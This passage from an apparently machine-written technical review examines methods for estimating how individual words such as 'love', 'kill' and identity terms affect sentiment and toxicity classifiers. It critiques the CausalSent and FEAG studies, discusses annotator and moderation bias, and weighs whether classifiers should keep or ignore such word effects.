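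Frees and Pollack's tests of the effect on the treated (ATT) are an exception, because they used "love" itself, apparently where the writers had put it, in reviews cut to 150 tokens. The estimates for planted effects of −50, −25, 25 and 50 points were about −20, −19, −7 and 3. Truncation would shrink the estimates if "love" occurred after the cut, but that can't explain a negative estimate for a positive effect. Frees and Pollack consider the test invalid for other reasons, so we can't tell from it how much of the error came from truncation.

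### An experiment that would measure the damage

Neither pair of researchers varied the length limit while keeping everything else the same, so the size of these errors in their estimates is unknown. The following experiment would measure it.

1. Keep only reviews of up to 500 tokens, which BERT can process whole even with a word added. Estimate the effect of "love" from the full text as a reference.
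2. Repeat the estimate on the same reviews with limits of 400, 256 and 150 tokens, using several random seeds for each.
3. At each limit, compare searching the full text, searching only the visible text, and discarding reviews where the word occurs only after the cut.
4. Repeat steps 1 and 2 using only reviews in which "love" occurs within the first 100 tokens and nowhere else. The word is then visible at every limit, so a change in the estimate must come from the loss of other text.

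Researchers could report with every estimate how many treated reviews contain the word only after the truncation point. Counting these reviews requires no training.

The experiment also needs a version with known effects. Frees and Pollack's algorithm for planting a word lets them choose the word's position, so they could place "asparagus" at random points in the review instead of at the front. This would reveal the shrinkage but not the confounding. The test proposed earlier, with "love" left in place and simulated labels, would include both if the labels depended on the full review, including the words after the cut.

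### Longer context windows

*Longformer* accepts 4,096 tokens, more than the longest IMDb review contains. With such a model, the input includes every occurrence of the word, prepending text cuts nothing off the end, and the analysis can adjust for the review's ending.

But the extra text also makes "love" easier to predict from its surroundings, which weakens overlap. Raising the limit from 150 to 4,096 tokens may reduce bias from missing confounders but lead to larger weights and a less precise estimate. The word may also become harder for the model to detect, because the two heads in Frees and Pollack's network receive a single pooled representation of the review. If pooling means averaging over tokens, "love" contributes 1/150 of the average in a 150-token input and 1/3,000 in the longest reviews.

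A longer window also changes the classifier being studied. If a website's toxicity filter reads 256 tokens, researchers should measure its response to a word with a 256-token window. They need the whole text only when estimating the word's effect on the label.

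## What has been found for real words, and what is it used for?

Frees and Pollack estimated the effect of "love" by training *CausalSent* three times on the IMDb reviews. They changed only the coefficient of L_effect, the loss term that ties the classifier's response to the estimated effect. The estimated effects on the share of positive labels ranged from 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points and averaged 2.9. The raw difference between reviews with and without the word is 18.4 points, so by this estimate about five sixths of it comes from the rest of the review.

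The range from 2.3 to 3.4 shows how much the result depends on one setting. It is not a confidence interval, because it leaves out sampling error and any bias that the three runs share. If "love" had been assigned at random to 5,000 of the 20,000 training reviews, a simple difference in means would have a 95% interval of about ±1.6 points, roughly three times as wide as that range.

Frees and Pollack also read random samples of reviews containing the string "love". They assumed that the word makes a review more positive only if the writer uses it approvingly and applies it to the film or something closely related. Few uses met both conditions. In the positive reviews, most were about characters falling in love or something other than the film. Several negative reviews expressed affection for something related to the film, such as the original it followed. Frees and Pollack concluded that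 2.9 points is realistic and that the raw difference is probably partly spurious.

The reading is good evidence against an effect of 18 points, but it can't distinguish an effect of 2.9 points from one of 1 or 5. It also covers only reviews whose writers chose the word, so it is evidence about the effect on the treated (ATT). Frees and Pollack's estimate of the ATT is −0.66 points, and it ranges from −0.77 to −0.59 across the same three settings. They don't trust this estimate because they had no valid way to test the method on planted effects.

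If both estimates were right, the effect of prepending "love" would follow from the formula that combines masked and prepended reviews. With a quarter of reviews containing the word,

2.9 = 0.25 × (−0.66) + 0.75 × R

which gives R = 4.1 points. The positive average would then come entirely from reviews to which a program had added "love" at the front. In reviews where people actually wrote it, the word would make a positive label slightly less likely. Frees and Pollack suggest that businesses could use such estimates to understand their own product reviews, but a business would want to know about the words its customers write. For "love", that is the estimate nobody trusts.

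### Ratings and "kill"

Bansal and Sharma estimated the effects of numerical ratings in IMDb reviews and of the word "kill" in Civil Comments. The table gives their estimates in percentage points. They don't report the raw differences, but these can be calculated from the group sizes implied by their accuracies for different groups of texts.

| Treatment and model | Raw difference | Direct | Doubly robust, propensity weights | Doubly robust, Riesz weights |
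|---|---|---|---|---|
| High rating, BERT | 76 | 71.9 | 45.1 | 52.5 |
| High rating, DistilBERT | 76 | 66.4 | 56.9 | 55.4 |
| "Kill", BERT | 33 | 18.5 | 36.3 | 15.8 |
| "Kill", DistilBERT | 33 | 19.1 | 24.2 | 15.1 |

Bansal and Sharma think the direct estimates overstate the treatment's effect and that the lower Riesz estimates correct this. That is plausible, since the direct estimate for ratings is very close to the raw difference. For "kill", however, the direct estimate already included most of the adjustment, and the Riesz weights lowered it by only another 3 or 4 points. One of the propensity estimates for "kill" is higher than the raw difference, which fits that method's poor results on planted effects.

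The untreated reviews originally had low ratings, so the 52.5 points come from comparing a high rating with a low one, rather than with no rating.

The estimate is better understood as the information that a rating adds to the prose, since the rating does not cause the label, which on IMDb is the writer's own score. The estimate still helps someone building a classifier decide how much weight to give the rating.

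### Identity words and annotator bias

Bansal and Sharma then applied the Riesz method to eight words in Civil Comments. The table below compares each estimate with the word's raw association with toxicity. The second column is the share of comments containing the word that are labelled toxic. About half of the comments in the balanced data are toxic, so the third column is that share minus 50 percentage points.

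| Word | Share toxic (%) | Share minus 50 | Estimated effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 66 | 16 | 22.3 |
| racist | 75 | 25 | 14.6 |
| black | 69 | 19 | 12.9 |
| white | 67 | 17 | 9.9 |
| hate | 68 | 18 | 5.8 |
| you're | 58 | 8 | 2.0 |
| president | 55 | 5 | 0.2 |
| guys | 58 | 8 | 0.1 |

Bansal and Sharma see the estimates for "gay" and "black" as possible signs of annotator bias. That inference works only if the true effect is known to be zero and the estimator has removed the confounding.

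An identity word plausibly has no true effect on the toxicity of a neutral sentence, but this is less certain across all comments. "They should all be locked up" is harsh whoever "they" are, but naming a group can turn the same sentence into hate speech, and an unprejudiced annotator might well rate it as more toxic. The average effect of an identity word could therefore be above zero without any bias.

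There is also little evidence that the estimator removed the confounding. "Guys" and "president" serve as negative controls because their true effect is presumably zero, and their estimates are close to zero. However, both had weak raw associations, so there was little confounding to remove. "Gay" is the only word whose figure rose after adjustment instead of falling. Comments that mention gay people might be milder than average in other respects, which would make the raw figure understate the word's effect, or the estimator might have overshot. A better control would be a harmless word with a raw association as strong as that of "gay", such as the name of a place that people mostly mention in angry arguments.

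Bansal and Sharma also treat "racist" as a positive control, with an expected effect of 1, or 100 points. Since about half of the comments are already toxic, no word could raise the toxic share by more than about 50 points. The estimate of 14.6 points has the expected sign, but there is no realistic value to compare it with.

Researchers seldom know which words decided a label, so they can rarely test a method on data where the right phrases are known. Ayers, Sanford and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks*, ran such a test on 28,386 posts about COVID-19 from the Chinese social network Weibo, some of which the platform had censored. They trained a network to find short phrases that predict censorship, then estimated each phrase's effect by linear regression on posts held out from training. Several of the phrases matched known reasons for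 censorship, with estimated effects ranging from 7 points for a mention of the Shincheonji Church to 26 for a mention of a provincial party secretary. These matches confirm that the method can find the right phrases, but the true sizes of their effects are unknown. Ayers and colleagues recommend using the results to choose phrases for a controlled experiment.

The same advice applies to identity words, and the experiment would be small. People could label 200 comments, each with and without the word "gay". If their labels differed between the two versions in 30% of pairs, the 95% interval would be about ±8 points, which is enough to distinguish an effect of 22 points from zero. Making half the comments neutral and half hostile would show whether annotators react to the word itself or to hostility towards a group.

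### Word effects in other classifiers

The estimates above are for labels, but more recent work measures how classifiers respond to words. Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o remove the words on each of several lists from comments while preserving the meaning, and recorded how BERT's toxicity prediction changed. Removing religious words lowered predicted toxicity by 43 points, removing words for sexual orientation by 49, and removing ethnic, religious or racial group names by 52. Removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67. The results for RoBERTa were similar.

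Ravuru and Srivastava point out that these figures are upper bounds, because the program removed several kinds of word at once when a comment contained them. Predicted toxicity can't fall by 50 points on average unless it started at an average of 50% or more, so the figures describe comments that the classifier already rated as fairly toxic. They therefore can't be compared with the 22 points for "gay", which is an average over all comments, and the gap between the two doesn't measure how much classifiers exaggerate.

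In sentiment classification, removing strongly positive or negative words with the same procedure changed BERT's output by an average of only 0.7 points on IMDb and 0.3 on SST-2. None of the 13 word lists tested had a significant effect. Ravuru and Srivastava explain that sentiment words are how a review expresses the sentiment that the label records. But their rewrites had to preserve the meaning, so GPT-4o could replace "superb" with another compliment. The result shows that BERT doesn't depend on particular compliments, but not what would happen if a compliment were removed without a replacement.

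*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found that commercial moderation services also often rely on identity words such as "black" to predict hate speech. The study used over five million queries to the services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and to Perspective API, a toxicity scorer from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. In one dataset of mostly machine-written statements, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. The services also missed a lot of hate speech without slurs. On the same dataset, Perspective API missed 75% of the hateful texts and Amazon's service missed 52%.

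To address the problem of the unknown true effect, Hartmann and colleagues wrote 34 pairs of words in one experiment, each pair naming a marginalised group and the corresponding dominant group, and swapped them in otherwise identical sentences. They chose pairs that convey the same or a neutral meaning, so a fair classifier should give both versions the same score. They avoided hostile pairs because these are hard to construct, so the experiment can't show how much a group's name should matter in an attack.

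They ran these tests in 2024, and platforms have since begun replacing such services with large language models that follow a written policy. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general-purpose language models and four systems built for moderation on three slurs that the targeted communities have partly reclaimed. None of the systems reliably agreed with annotators from those communities, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Because the same slur can express pride or contempt, its effect should be large in some texts and zero in others, and an average would describe it poorly. There don't yet seem to be insert-and-mask estimates for these newer moderation systems.

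### Training a classifier to match the estimate

Bansal and Sharma's main use for their estimates is a training method called Feature Effect Augmentation (FEAG).

1. Estimate the word's effect τ on the label with the Riesz method.
2. Copy the training texts and switch the word in each copy.
3. Change some of the copies' labels so that the average label shifts by τ.
4. Train a new classifier on the originals and the copies, counting errors on the copies a tenth as much.

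A second version leaves the training texts unchanged and adds a penalty to the loss. The penalty has the same form as L_effect in *CausalSent*. Bansal and Sharma used the version with copies in their experiments because it scales better and is easier to optimise. In either version, a user can replace the estimate with any other target. If the user sets τ to zero, every copy keeps its original label, which trains the classifier to ignore the word.

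The evaluation of FEAG divides the test texts into four groups, according to their label and whether they contain the word. A classifier that relies too heavily on "kill" will do badly on harmless comments that contain it and on toxic comments that don't. Total accuracy is the share of all test texts classified correctly. Average group accuracy is the mean of the four groups' accuracies, so a small group counts as much as a large one. Each cell of the table gives total accuracy and then average group accuracy, in per cent.

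| Data and model | Ordinary training | Word removed | FEAG, zero effect | FEAG, estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial comments, BERT | 87.8 / 51.0 | 82.8 / 61.2 | 87.0 / 52.0 | 87.6 / 52.4 |
| Artificial comments, DistilBERT | 87.9 / 51.4 | 83.2 / 58.7 | 86.7 / 55.5 | 87.8 / 52.5 |
| "Kill", BERT | 79.4 / 65.2 | 78.4 / 66.0 | 78.9 / 65.9 | 79.7 / 66.3 |
| "Kill", DistilBERT | 79.0 / 65.0 | 79.0 / 65.8 | 78.5 / 65.4 | 79.4 / 66.4 |
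| Ratings, BERT | 89.0 / 56.3 | 78.7 / 76.8 | 89.3 / 68.0 | 89.4 / 63.4 |
| Ratings, DistilBERT | 89.3 / 62.4 | 75.5 / 73.8 | 88.4 / 72.4 | 90.2 / 67.3 |

On the two real datasets, FEAG with the estimated effect had the highest total accuracy of the four options. Bansal and Sharma conclude that it offers the best compromise between total accuracy and average group accuracy. Two general methods that rebalance the groups during training had higher average group accuracy on both datasets, but lowered total accuracy by roughly 2 to 15 points.

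The artificial comments are a poor test of that compromise. The planted effect there was 50 points, so an originally harmless comment with the word "Treated" had an even chance of getting a toxic label, and so did an originally toxic comment with "Untreated". In all other cases, the label matched the treatment. So no classifier can be expected to beat the rule "toxic if Treated, harmless if Untreated", which ignores the comment itself. The rule scores about 87.9%, the same as ordinary training. A version of FEAG that used propensity weights learned this rule. It classified every text correctly in two groups and every text incorrectly in the other two.

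The gains on "kill" are small. The accuracies imply a test set of 844 comments, only 46 of which are harmless comments containing "kill". Ordinary training with BERT classified 6% of those 46 correctly, FEAG with the estimated effect 10%, and removing the word 15%. One likely reason all three did so poorly is that Bansal and Sharma had discarded most of the comments with "kill" that a small classifier rated harmless, so the remaining ones tend to look toxic for other reasons too.

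The differences are largest for ratings, where a target of zero gave an average group accuracy about 5 points higher than the estimate did with both models. With BERT, total accuracy barely fell. Removing the rating gave even higher average group accuracy but much lower total accuracy. With BERT on IMDb, average group accuracy was 76.8% after removing the rating and 68.0% with FEAG, although Bansal and Sharma write in their caption that FEAG's was the highest on that dataset.

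They don't report how strongly the trained classifiers respond to the word, so it is unclear whether FEAG brought the effect close to its target. Errors on the copies counted only a tenth as much, so the effect might have moved only part of the way to the target.

### Should a classifier keep the effect or ignore the word?

A word's effect can be worth keeping because an unreliable cue can still be informative. Removing ratings, for example, lowered total accuracy by 10 to 14 points. When Ravuru and Srivastava deleted every direction in BERT's representation that linearly predicts the presence of certain sentiment words, accuracy on IMDb fell from 92% to 72%.

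The reason to ignore a word is that its association with the label may not last. Wang and Culotta give the example of Steven Spielberg, whose name is associated with positive reviews, though that could change if he made a bad film. They removed words that their word classifier marked as spurious and tested the resulting model on sentences where those words point to the wrong label. AUC on these sentences rose by up to 20% for film reviews and 30% for Kindle reviews. It fell by about 20% on sentences where the words point to the right label, and because these sentences were more numerous, overall performance gradually declined.

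The better choice therefore depends on how often the cue will be misleading. In Bansal and Sharma's IMDb test set, the rating pointed to the wrong label in about 12% of reviews. The BERT classifier trained with the estimated effect got 31% of those reviews right and 97% of the others. Without ratings, the figures were 74% and 79%. If these accuracies stayed the same, removing ratings would give higher overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of reviews had misleading ratings. A target of zero would overtake the estimated effect at about 12%, the share in this test set, which is why the two were almost tied.

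Keeping the effect of ratings seems right as long as people continue to give honest scores. But the benefit is probably smaller than these results suggest, because Bansal and Sharma trained on only 1,354 reviews. A classifier trained on the full 25,000 would be better at classifying reviews from their prose and would rely less on the rating.

Identity words need different treatment because the estimated effect may itself reflect prejudice. Applying FEAG to "gay" with the estimated effect of 22.3 points would mean inserting the word into harmless comments and relabelling about 45% of them as toxic. Bansal and Sharma instead advise setting the target effect to zero when a dataset has a biased effect that fairness requires removing.

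Reducing a classifier's reliance on identity words can improve its accuracy on the kinds of comments it handles worst. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained the last layer of a toxicity classifier on data in which words from their lists, most of which were about identity, were equally common in toxic and harmless comments. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight groups. With BERT, the lowest of these 16 accuracies rose from 59% to 72%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

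But suppressing these words can also leave people less protected, because a classifier that can't use a group's name has trouble telling an attack on people from a complaint about something else. In another experiment, Ravuru and Srivastava compared a classifier trained to discount their lists with one trained to discount a list of insults. The first was more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight groups but less accurate on toxic ones.

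A single target for the average effect, whether zero or 22 points, is too crude for such words. A zero target in FEAG also applies to hostile comments, where a group's name may rightly affect the classification. It would be better to require a zero effect only in neutral sentences, such as those Hartmann and colleagues used, and to learn the effect elsewhere from labelled examples. Reclaimed slurs would still be a problem, because the correct label can depend on who is speaking, which may not be clear from the text.
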